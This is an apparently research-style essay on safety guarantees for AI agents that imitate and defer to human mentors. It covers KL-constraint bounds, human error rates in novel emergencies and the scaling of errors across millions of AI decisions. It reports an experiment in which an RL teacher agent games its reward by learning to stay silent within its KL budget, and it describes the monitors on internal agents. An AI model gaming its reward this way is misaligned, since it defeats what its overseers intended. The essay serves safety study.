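The guarantee is weaker for events that depend on many steps, because the small excess allowed at each step compounds. If θ stays at 1% for 1,000 steps, the bound allows some sequences to become about 21,000 times as likely. The paper's Theorem 5 gives only an extremely loose limit on the probability of any bad event over a fixed period. In a favourable case with two possible actions, 100 steps, a starting weight of one half on the mentor's true policy, and a 90% chance that this policy stays among the leading guesses, the limit is below 100% only if the mentor's own probability of causing the event is less than about 1 in 10⁹²³.

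Cohen and colleagues still have a good reason to care about small probabilities. They argue that people should worry much less about an event whose probability rises from 1% to 2% than about one whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1%. People already keep the probability of most devastating events below 1%, and a rule that considers only average losses can miss the second kind of increase.

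All of these bounds require the mentor's true policy to be on the imitator's list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The designers must also estimate that policy's starting weight, and the paper gives no general method for doing so. Even a perfect imitator will skip one inspection in 500 if the mentor does.

### Staying close to an imitator

An agent that only imitates can't do much better than its mentor, so developers often start with an imitator and then train it to earn more reward without straying too far from its original behavior. Cohen and colleagues note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers train leading language models this way. Developers usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an observer would expect to get from watching the agent that it isn't the original imitator. If the imitator takes an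 action with probability *p* and the agent takes it for certain, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1/*p*, in units called nats.

A total budget would limit bad habits if it were measured against the mentor himself. Each skipped inspection would use 6.2 nats, the logarithm of 500, so a lifetime budget of 20 nats would allow only three. But developers only have a model of the mentor, and it updates as it goes. After several skipped inspections in a row, the model predicts that the operator will keep skipping them, so the next one uses almost none of the budget.

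Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to the mentor, while the agent is infinitely far from the mentor. Suppose the mentor never takes some action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time because it can't rule the action out, and the agent copies the imitator. The first two distances are tiny, but the third is infinite because the agent sometimes does something the mentor never does.

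Their Theorem 1 shows that this gap can be large enough to make the constraint nearly useless. Once some unprecedented event has occurred, there is a policy that earns almost the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from an ideal Bayesian imitator. The bound on the divergence depends on a constant and on the lengths of the programs that describe the event, the goal, and a number related to the target reward. It doesn't depend on how long the agent will run or how safe the mentor is.

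The proof uses the same sort of twin as Theorem 11. For every policy on the imitator's list, there is another that behaves identically until the event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Its program is only a little longer, so it starts with a reasonable share of the weight, and the two can't be told apart before the event. If the extra program is 20 bits long, the share is about one in a million, and switching to the second policy uses about 14 nats. In Theorem 11, the twin makes the agent cautious, but here it allows the agent to do something the mentor would never do.

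More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep running into unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

One experiment tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. A language model called Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and another model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1. The agent received this score as its reward. Mixtral was also the imitator, and the agent's total divergence from it over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments) couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats.

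The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which scored a neutral 0.5, and the short turns left room for more replies. The agent used most of its 20 nats to establish this silence. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost no additional nats. The 10-nat agent did the same thing less reliably. In longer conversations, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the ordinary Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

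With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a human teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably much further from human teachers than from Mixtral. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that an imitator gives too much credence to simple behaviour, which an agent can then exploit, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are usually simple.

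Other ways of measuring distance can be worse than KL divergence. Under total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtracting them, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the mentor. KL divergence at least imposes an infinite penalty for doing anything to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring how close the agent stays to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability found among its leading guesses about the mentor. This imitator almost certainly never overestimates how likely the mentor is to do something, so an agent that stays within a given distance of it also stays within that distance of the mentor. They call the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent sometimes has to ask for help instead of acting, and nobody yet knows how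 to build a practical version.

Even then, the budget has to be very small to keep rare events unlikely. If the mentor has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster over the agent's whole run, a budget of 10 nats allows that chance to rise to about 76%, and a budget of 1 nat allows it to rise to about 9.5%. Keeping it below 1% would take a budget of about 0.08 nats for the whole run.

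## How often do people err when a situation is new, fast and high-stakes?

The senior operator's rate of one severe error in 100,000 decisions is an invented average over all his work, most of which is routine. His rate may be far higher in a storm than on an ordinary day, and an agent that asks for help only when it finds no safe plan will mostly call him during storms. Engineers in the nuclear industry have tried for more than forty years to estimate how much error rates rise in such conditions. Psychologists have tested the same thing by surprising airline pilots in simulators.

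### How engineers put a number on human error

To assess the risk of a nuclear plant, engineers need to know the chance that a pump fails and the chance that someone forgets to switch it on. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted an early set of methods for US regulators in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Their method, known as THERP, breaks a job into small steps and estimates the chance of getting each one wrong. The final version of the handbook contains estimated error probabilities for analysts to use in a plant's overall risk assessment.

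THERP also has a curve for emergencies, which gives the chance that a control-room team as a whole will fail to diagnose the problem in the time available. Failure is close to certain if the team has only a minute and rare if it has an hour. The curve rests largely on expert judgement, because there is little data from real emergencies.

Jerry Williams proposed a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), in 1985. The analyst first picks the generic task that most resembles the job. Each one comes with a typical chance of error:

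| Generic task | Chance of error |
| --- | --- |
| Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Changing a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| Complex task that needs a lot of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple task, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, well-practised, quick task that needs little skill | 0.02 |
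| Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar task, done several times an hour by an experienced, motivated person with time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 |
| Responding to a system's command with an automated system supervising | 0.00002 |

A ninth category covers tasks that fit none of the other eight. The error rate for the totally unfamiliar task is nearly 1,400 times the rate for the completely familiar one.

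The analyst then adjusts the figure for conditions that make mistakes more likely. Williams listed 38 of them, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with the situation can multiply the chance of error by up to 17 and a shortage of time by up to 11, while ill health multiplies it by only about 1.2. The analyst decides what share of each maximum applies:

$$\text{chance of error} = N \times \prod_j \big[(M_j - 1)\,s_j + 1\big]$$

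Here *N* is the figure for the generic task, *M<sub>j</sub>* is the maximum multiplier for condition *j*, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the share of that multiplier that applies, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the senior operator is putting a line back into service. He follows a procedure and does some checking, so *N* is 0.003, or about one error in 333 attempts. Now suppose a storm has left the grid in a state he has never seen, so the full multiplier of 17 applies. He also has less time than he needs, and the analyst rates the shortage at half the maximum, which gives a time multiplier of (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. His chance of error is then 0.003 × 17 × 6, or about 0.31, which is almost one error in three attempts.

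This is the chance that he gets the task wrong, which is much higher than the chance that he blacks out the region, because a relay or a colleague catches most mistakes and some do no harm. If the fraction of his mistakes that are severe stayed the same, his invented rate of one in 100,000 would rise to about one in 1,000. That fraction would probably go up, though, since there is less time to notice and undo a mistake in a storm.

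The result depends heavily on the analyst's choice of shares:

| Share of unfamiliarity multiplier | Share of time multiplier | Chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.3% |
| A quarter | A quarter | 5% |
| Half | Half | 16% |
| All | Half | 31% |
| All | All | 56% |

Two sensible analysts could easily disagree about whether to apply half of each multiplier or a quarter, and their estimates would differ by a factor of about three. They could also start from different base probabilities. An analyst who called the storm a "totally unfamiliar task" would start at 0.55 and shouldn't multiply by 17, because the task's description already includes the unfamiliarity. Multiplying anyway would give 9.35, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

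### How well the estimates hold up

In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked HEART against thirty years of newer research. They reviewed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and other sources, and kept the 180 papers that had at least ten participants per condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable data on errors.

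They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions and their multipliers were still fit for purpose. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they kept a multiplier even without new evidence for it, as long as there was none against it. Some conditions had hardly any research behind them. The multipliers are also meant to be worst cases, which the two researchers chose using the clustering of the data and their own judgement. Williams invented the method and his company helped pay for the review, so he wasn't a neutral judge of it.

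Bell and Williams think the evidence leaves little doubt that these conditions affect performance, or about which matter more than others, but they accept that the size of the effects is uncertain. They estimate that time pressure makes errors about 11 times as likely and boredom about 1.4 times. It would be surprising if boredom turned out to matter more than time pressure, but the true figure for time pressure could plausibly be 5 instead of 11.

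They cite validation studies that found that HEART's estimates broadly correlate with known data and that its insights are about as good as those of more complicated methods. One of these studies compared predictions with the performance of nuclear crews in simulated emergencies. That is a reasonable record for a quick method, but estimates that broadly correlate with the data can still be wrong by a large factor in any particular case. HEART is probably much better at showing which of two situations is more dangerous than at giving the actual probability of error in either.

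Low error rates are particularly hard to check. If an operator fails a routine task four times in 10,000, researchers would have to watch about 10,000 attempts to see four failures. If he fails an unfamiliar task 30% of the time, 20 attempts should produce about six failures. An experiment can test the high rates at the top of the table with fairly few attempts, but the ratio between top and bottom also depends on the low rates, which few experiments could confirm.

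Multiplying the conditions together can also produce impossible probabilities. Bell and Williams added distraction to the list, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day, which makes people about 2.4 times as likely to err at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon. If the storm hits at three in the morning while the phone keeps ringing, the operator's chance of error comes out at nearly 300%, so the conditions can't all multiply like that. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since compiled tables of human-error data, including the combined effects of several conditions and a list of situations in which a high percentage of people failed.

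### Pilots who don't know what is coming

Airline pilots are good subjects for studying how surprise affects experts, because they train regularly for emergencies and researchers can test them in realistic simulators where nobody gets hurt.

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published one such test in 2013. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a 747 simulator and gave them a stall, a sudden change of wind close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off, as *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes. All 18 responded correctly every time when the emergencies appeared just as they do in training. But the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they hadn't met before, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*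 (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also took longer to respond when the event surprised them.

Even if each pilot had a 15% chance of making at least one mistake, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing 18 clean performances in a row. So although Casner's experiment clearly shows that performance got worse, it can't show that error rates in the familiar version were anywhere near HEART's 0.0004.

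Landman and colleagues (2017) pointed out that Casner's team didn't report checking whether the pilots were surprised. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, they ran a more controlled test with 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. Every pilot faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half of them faced the unannounced stall first. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

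The pilots first had a briefing on how to recover and practised on eight upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last stall until they got it right. The researchers told them that the announced stall would happen as they crossed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, they said that the next part of the session was about illusions of movement. They asked each pilot to rate how sick he felt on a scale next to the throttle, and hit the plane with a strong tailwind while he was looking away.

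The researchers scored four steps of the recovery:

| Step | Pilots who missed it, stall announced | Pilots who missed it, stall a surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off automatic engine control early | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Push the nose down first | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Ease the load on the wings enough | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

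Overall, the pilots missed 34 of 80 steps when they expected the stall and 60 of 80 when they didn't. Their average time to first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised than when warned. One said afterwards that he had a different mental image of the task and "had to switch".

These increases are much smaller than HEART's multipliers. When surprised, pilots missed the most important step, pushing the nose down, three and a half times as often, and missed a step of any kind less than twice as often. But large multipliers are possible only when the starting rate is low, since a pilot who misses a step 20% of the time when warned can't miss it 17 times as often when surprised. These pilots had also practised stalls minutes earlier, so they faced a familiar problem at an unexpected time.

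All 20 pilots recovered, and none came close to a critical safety limit, so none of these missed steps was a severe error. Because the distraction was part of the surprise, it's hard to say how much of the delay came from looking away. Many pilots also missed steps in the announced version, so the practice may have been too short to make them proficient. The researchers couldn't rule out that full proficiency would protect against surprise.

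The same mistake has killed people in real flights. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* recounts how the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 met an unexpected stall near Buffalo, New York, in 2009 and pulled back on the controls when they should have pushed forward. They overrode the plane's automatic protection, and the plane crashed.

People may err in these situations partly because a sudden threat takes up their attention. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that pilots who were more severely startled by simulated events were slower to respond in a second, sound-based task. The researchers didn't find this relationship when they compared types of event, probably because the events also differed in other ways, such as workload.

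### Do people do better when more is at stake?

High stakes can make people perform worse. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), by Dan Ariely and colleagues, reports experiments in rural India and at US universities in which people did various tasks for pay. The payments ranged from small to very large compared with what participants usually earned, and the largest generally made performance worse. Extra money did help when the task was pressing keys quickly, which needed only effort.

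People in the experiments were trying to win money, and someone trying to avoid causing a regional blackout may react differently. But avoiding a disaster, like winning the money, takes more than effort, so the result isn't encouraging.

Research on stress gives only a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Bell and Williams found only a few studies with usable numbers in thirty years of research. The estimates ranged from almost no effect to slightly more than double the error rate. Bell and Williams raised HEART's multiplier for high emotional stress from 1.3 to 2, and they suspect that the true figure is higher but can't say by how much.

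This experiment may be impossible to do properly, because nobody can ethically make a pilot believe he is about to die. The pilots in Landman's study knew they were in a simulator. They rated their anxiety at about 3 out of 10 for the announced stall and 4 for the surprise stall, a difference that could be due to chance, and their heart rates rose by about the same amount in both. Estimates of high-stakes errors therefore mostly come from people who had little at stake.

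### When to trust an expert's instinct

When there is no time to work out an answer, experts have to rely on intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how good that intuition is. Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had mostly found biases and overconfidence. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together to find out where they actually disagreed.

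Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the cues a person sees to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those regularities. A fire commander sees many fires and soon finds out whether he judged each one correctly. Someone who picks shares or predicts politics decades ahead gets cues that predict little and feedback that arrives late, so experience doesn't help much.

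An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right. People can be very confident in baseless judgements, since confidence depends a lot on how coherent the story seems. Someone can also be expert in one part of a job but not in another part that feels similar to them.

The senior operator's intuition about an overloaded line is probably excellent, because he has seen thousands of them and the meters show him within minutes whether he was right. He may have seen one region-wide collapse in thirty years, or none, and the early signs of one could look just like an ordinary bad evening. He would have an instinct about what to do in either case, and could easily feel equally sure of both.

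Emergency drills can produce this kind of false expertise. Pilots who always practise a stall the same way get prompt feedback, but they learn to recognise the drill. Geven, the airline pilot who worked with Casner, said that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and typical training leaves this out.

### When people save the day

Even so, people sometimes handle situations that no procedure covers, and it is hard to see what else could have handled them. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US aviation regulator, argue that checklists will eventually be insufficient because an advanced aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a response to each. When no checklist applies, someone has to solve the problem on the spot. Hancock and colleagues expect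 such events to become rarer and stranger as automation improves.

The best-known recent example is Qantas Flight 32. In 2010, an engine on this Airbus A380 broke apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Pieces of it went through the wing and damaged the fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The cockpit computer produced a long stream of warnings and checklists, and the crew had to decide which still made sense for the damaged plane. They identified the systems they could still use, checked that they could control the plane at landing speed, and landed back in Singapore with no injuries.

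*Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for Europe's aviation regulator, cites the crew's self-control, confidence, leadership and teamwork as evidence that surprise can be managed effectively. The crew also had some luck. The plane could still fly, so they had well over an hour in the air to work through the problem, and there were extra pilots in the cockpit because one captain was assessing another.

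In HEART's terms, the situation was about as unfamiliar as possible, but the crew weren't badly short of time. For the senior operator's task, removing the time pressure while keeping the full unfamiliarity lowers the chance of error from 31% to 5%. That is still 17 times the routine rate, but a crew with an hour can also find and fix its mistakes, whereas the crew of Flight 3407 had only seconds.

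People can sometimes prevent a disaster even without plenty of time. NASA researchers describe a crew whose cockpit filled with thick black smoke while their displays flickered for two minutes and then went dark. The crew still made an emergency landing, and everyone got out unhurt.

Training can probably make this sort of performance more common. NLR and the airline KLM taught 40 volunteer pilots a simple technique for dealing with surprises. In simulator tests, pilots who used it were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. The researchers thought the pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last.

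Accident records make people look worse than they are because they leave out the emergencies that crews handled well. The Flight Safety Foundation observes that recent accidents have mostly involved highly unusual events that surprised or overwhelmed the pilots. This is partly because aircraft now rarely fail in ordinary ways, and partly because pilots handle the ordinary failures. To estimate how often people fail in novel emergencies, we would need to know about all of them, including the many that ended safely and got little attention.

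### How big is the gap?

If HEART's figures are right, an error is about 100 times as likely in an unfamiliar situation with too little time as in a routine procedure. It is about 1,400 times as likely in the least familiar kind of task as in the most practised. In Landman's experiment, pilots missed each step about 1.5 to 3.5 times as often when surprised, but their starting error rates were much higher than HEART's and they had just rehearsed the problem. The pilot experiments are too small to show whether the gap is tenfold or hundredfold at the low rates that matter for severe errors.

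It seems fairly safe to say that an expert who gets a routine task wrong less than 1% of the time will often get an unfamiliar, urgent version wrong more than 10% of the time. The senior operator's error rate, estimated at 31%, could easily be 10% or 60%. It's much less clear how often these errors would be severe, because nearly all the data are counts of mistakes of any size, and the people who made them were usually in no danger.

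## Does a mentor's clean record carry over to situations the mentor never faced?

A company choosing a mentor for its grid agent will probably look for someone who has never caused a severe error. Surgeons cite similar records, such as a series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule that Hanley and Lippman-Hand had formalised in 1983. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, and *n* is over 30, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level.

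The rule follows from the formula for getting through *n* decisions without an error. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A senior operator who retires after 60,000 decisions without a severe error has shown only that his rate of severe errors is probably below one in 20,000. To show that it is probably below one in 100,000, he would need 300,000 such decisions, which would take him 150 years.

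*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts, that is good evidence that its harm rate is one in 200 rather than one in 100, because the clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. But it is weak evidence for a rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000, because the result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. The operator's thirty clean years are similarly weak evidence for distinguishing between low accident rates. Someone who initially thought his rate was equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 200,000 should be only 57% confident in the lower rate after seeing that record.

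All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Kaur calls this distributional validity and lists it among the minimum requirements for any safety test. A mentor's record doesn't meet that requirement if an agent chooses which cases the mentor sees.

### Which cases reach the mentor

Suppose a mentor has made 100,000 decisions, 100 of them novel, and got 30% of the novel ones wrong. The example counts mistakes of any size, and the 30% error rate is close to the estimate for the operator's unfamiliar, hurried task in a storm.

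| Kind of decision | Number | Error rate | Expected errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Novel | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.0004 | 40 |

The mentor's record gives an error rate of 0.04%, or one in 2,500 decisions. Now an agent takes over the familiar decisions and asks the mentor only about the novel ones. He gets 30% of these wrong, which is 750 times his recorded rate. A company that relied on his record would expect 0.04 errors per 100 of the agent's questions rather than 30.

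The mentor would have made these errors anyway, so deferring doesn't cause them. But even if the agent never errs on familiar decisions, the total only falls from 40 to 30, leaving three quarters of the errors.

A clean record can hide the same problem. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is strange, one in ten of those ends in a severe error, and the senior operator makes no other severe errors. His overall rate is then one in 100,000, as in the earlier examples. He will meet about six strange cases in his career and has a 55% chance of retiring with a clean record. Six cases are too few for the 3/*n* rule, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% on his severe error rate in such cases. So his clean record doesn't rule out that he would get more than a third of the agent's questions badly wrong.

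*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, describes a partial remedy. Testers sort situations into classes and re-weight the results by how often each class is likely to occur in use. If half of the agent's questions are novel and half are familiar, the mentor's expected error rate is 15%. This requires a decent estimate of the error rate in each class, and the novel class has the least data. According to the paper, modelling how often each class occurs also seems impossible at first sight.

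A log can at least help estimate how often something new turns up. The Good-Turing method, which dates from 1953, estimates the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to an unseen species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of sightings. If the operator's log of 60,000 decisions contains six kinds of trouble that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next decision brings a new kind is about one in 10,000.

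*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit on the chance that the next case brings a new kind of failure. A developer can check the limit after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough without invalidating the guarantee. But the limit covers only how often a new kind of failure will appear, not how well anyone will handle it. The test cases also have to come from the same mix of situations as real use, or from a mix that differs in a known way. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of an unseen failure never rises as testing continues if the mix stays fixed, but an agent that changes the world it works in can change the mix.

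### Situations that no person would have created

Suppose the agent has run the grid for three years. It keeps some lines closer to their limits than any person would, because it can adjust them every few minutes, and it has found combinations of settings that nobody had tried. One night it finds no safe plan and hands control to the senior operator. In thirty years, he has only worked on a grid run by people. He has no practice recovering it from this state because he would never have let it get there.

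Ebtekar and Cohen raise this as an open question about their guarantee, which relies on mentors being safe even though each one takes over a situation that other policies have shaped. Their design could put a mentor in a difficult position. In an emergency, the agent gives up control for one step and then checks again, and any of its mentors may take that step, including one who knows little about the problem. Since the agent hands over control less and less often, its own actions make up nearly all of the history that the mentors inherit.

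The safety result covers states of the grid as well as single actions, so the agent won't be the first to bring about a state with a short enough description. The protection is much weaker for a state made up of hundreds of individually ordinary settings, because the bound weakens as the description gets longer.

The result also exempts the mentor's own actions, even when the agent created the situation in which he acts. Operators often leave two lines near their limits on a busy evening, so the agent may do the same. If the mentor then takes a third line out of service without realising the other two are near their limits, he causes the blackout. A diary like the one Kosoy proposed would help him if the agent's entries were accurate and he had time to read them.

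### Instinct and reflection outside familiar ground

In 2018 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI safety for many years, argued that designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to prove that an AI added to a team of humans is safe too. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason to expect human judgement to be different. He had previously thought of human failings as like software bugs that show up in rare cases, but the comparison with machine learning made him suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly almost everywhere else. He was thinking mainly of people's values, especially once AI has given them much more power, but the argument applies to judgement in general.

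One commenter replied that reflection is dangerous and instinct guards against it. For example, someone's grand theory might require killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and only his gut tells him that this is wrong. Dai answered that people can't trust their instincts outside the narrow range of cases that formed them. He imagined a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. He asked whether it is all right to switch the game off, and whether it matters if the game is saved first with no plan to resume it, or if an identical copy is running somewhere else. Leaving the game on forever isn't a safe default either, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

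The commenter's example is good evidence that instinct can stop someone from committing a harm people have always known, such as killing, but it gives no reason to expect instinct to react the same way to new kinds of harm. Dai's example shows that instinct can fail to give an answer, but not that reflection does any better.

The discussion under his post suggests that reflection can fail in a similar way. Another reader tried to answer Dai's questions with computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle that the crime lies in irreversibly destroying something unique. Dai responded with the example of a creature that suffers terribly with no end in sight. Under the principle, people would keep it alive for what others could learn from it. The reader replied that the principle was only meant to make sense in a variety of real-life situations. Careful thought had produced a rule that worked in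 ordinary cases but failed in a strange one.

Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should act as checks on each other, which is probably the best conclusion from the exchange. If the senior operator's calculations favour a switching plan but his instinct is against it, he has a good reason to stop and ask a colleague. But Dai also pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, particularly when someone wants a particular answer, and that a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. A person who notices that he is confused still may not know which action is safe.

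A researcher who joined a later discussion thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from, while human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one people evolved in. This is a fair point about reasoning in general, but people adapted to new environments over generations and made many mistakes along the way, whereas an operator facing a possible blackout has a few minutes and one attempt.

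Some philosophers doubt instinct more radically, arguing that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that makes them unreliable. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that anyone trying to align AI with human values has to address these evolutionary debunking arguments. If the arguments succeed, they apply to familiar situations as well as strange ones. They probably also cast doubt on reflection, which has to start from some of the same values.

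### When the mentor can simply stop

A mentor may not need to solve an unfamiliar problem. Ebtekar and Cohen require only that he know one safe action, such as shutting the agent down, which usually takes much less skill than finding the right answer. He also doesn't have to notice that the situation is unusual, because the agent's call signals it.

Stopping in novel cases lowers the mentor's error rate only if it does harm less often than trying to solve them would. Suppose he would get 30% of novel cases wrong if he tried to solve them all, but he stops everything in 90% of them and tries to solve the rest. If stopping does harm 2% of the time, his error rate on novel cases falls from 30% to about 5%. If stopping does harm half the time, his error rate rises to 48%.

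People can also generalise from a few cases. The senior operator understands why lines overload, so his 60,000 ordinary decisions teach him something about the seventh unusual one. An outsider can only infer the 39% limit from six clean cases, but the operator's true error rate could be far lower. However, researchers' high error estimates for unfamiliar tasks come from people who were already using everything they knew, so the ability to generalise isn't a reason to lower those estimates further.

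In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed what can go wrong when many machines stop to ask for help at once. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage hit nearly a third of the city and that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals, while Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean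 moving particular cars first.

According to Waymo, the same approach had worked in smaller outages, but that good record didn't carry over to a larger one. The company eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves, so even stopping took planning. Waymo is now giving the cars more information about outages so that they can act "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but the cars will also decide for themselves in some situations where they used to ask.

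Stopping the agent does the most harm when the situation gets worse while people decide what to do, as with an overloaded power line. The agent's past work can make stopping it more dangerous. If the grid has come to depend on thousands of small adjustments a year that no person makes, switching the agent off on a cold evening is something nobody has tried, and the mentor's record doesn't cover that either.

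## What happens to a human error rate when an AI takes millions of decisions?

Suppose a company finds a mentor far better than the senior operator, who makes only one severe error per 10 million decisions, no matter how strange the situation. At 200 decisions a day, 250 days a year, this mentor makes 2 million decisions in a forty-year career and has about an 18% chance of ever making a severe error. If an agent learns to match him exactly and its copies together make 100 million decisions a day, they will make about ten severe errors every day.

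| Exposure | Decisions | Expected severe errors | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentor, one year | 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Mentor, whole career | 2 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| Fleet, one hour | 4.2 million | 0.42 | 34% |
| Fleet, one day | 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| Fleet, one year | 36.5 billion | 3,650 | Practically certain |

The fleet makes as many decisions every 29 minutes as the mentor makes in his career. To have the same 18% chance of a severe error over forty years as he has over his career, it would need an error rate of about one in 7.3 trillion, which is 730,000 times lower than his. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that rate just by watching the fleet would take about 22 trillion decisions without a severe error, or 600 years of operation.

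### How many decisions AI systems already take

The figure of 100 million decisions a day is invented but not far-fetched. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers the company's use of its own AI model, Claude. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month, or over 32 million a day. At one severe error in 10 million, a billion decisions would produce about 100 severe errors.

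This doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents made 100 severe errors. Many of the decisions were probably small steps, such as opening a file, that could do little harm. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. But a monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones, so the share it blocks isn't an error rate. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 to people.

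These counts also show that the number of errors per decision depends on what counts as a decision. If the senior operator counts a switching job as one decision and an agent completes the same job in 50 steps, each counted as a decision, an agent with his error rate per decision will make about 50 times as many severe errors per job. Anyone who promises an equal error rate has to specify whether it is per step, per job or per some other unit.

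OpenAI has far more users, with 1.2 billion a week according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A year earlier, it had 800 million (OpenAI, 2025), and its service for software developers was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. That is enough for 100 million decisions a day even if each one uses 86,000 tokens. Most of OpenAI's users only ask a chatbot questions, but over 35 million a week use its agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

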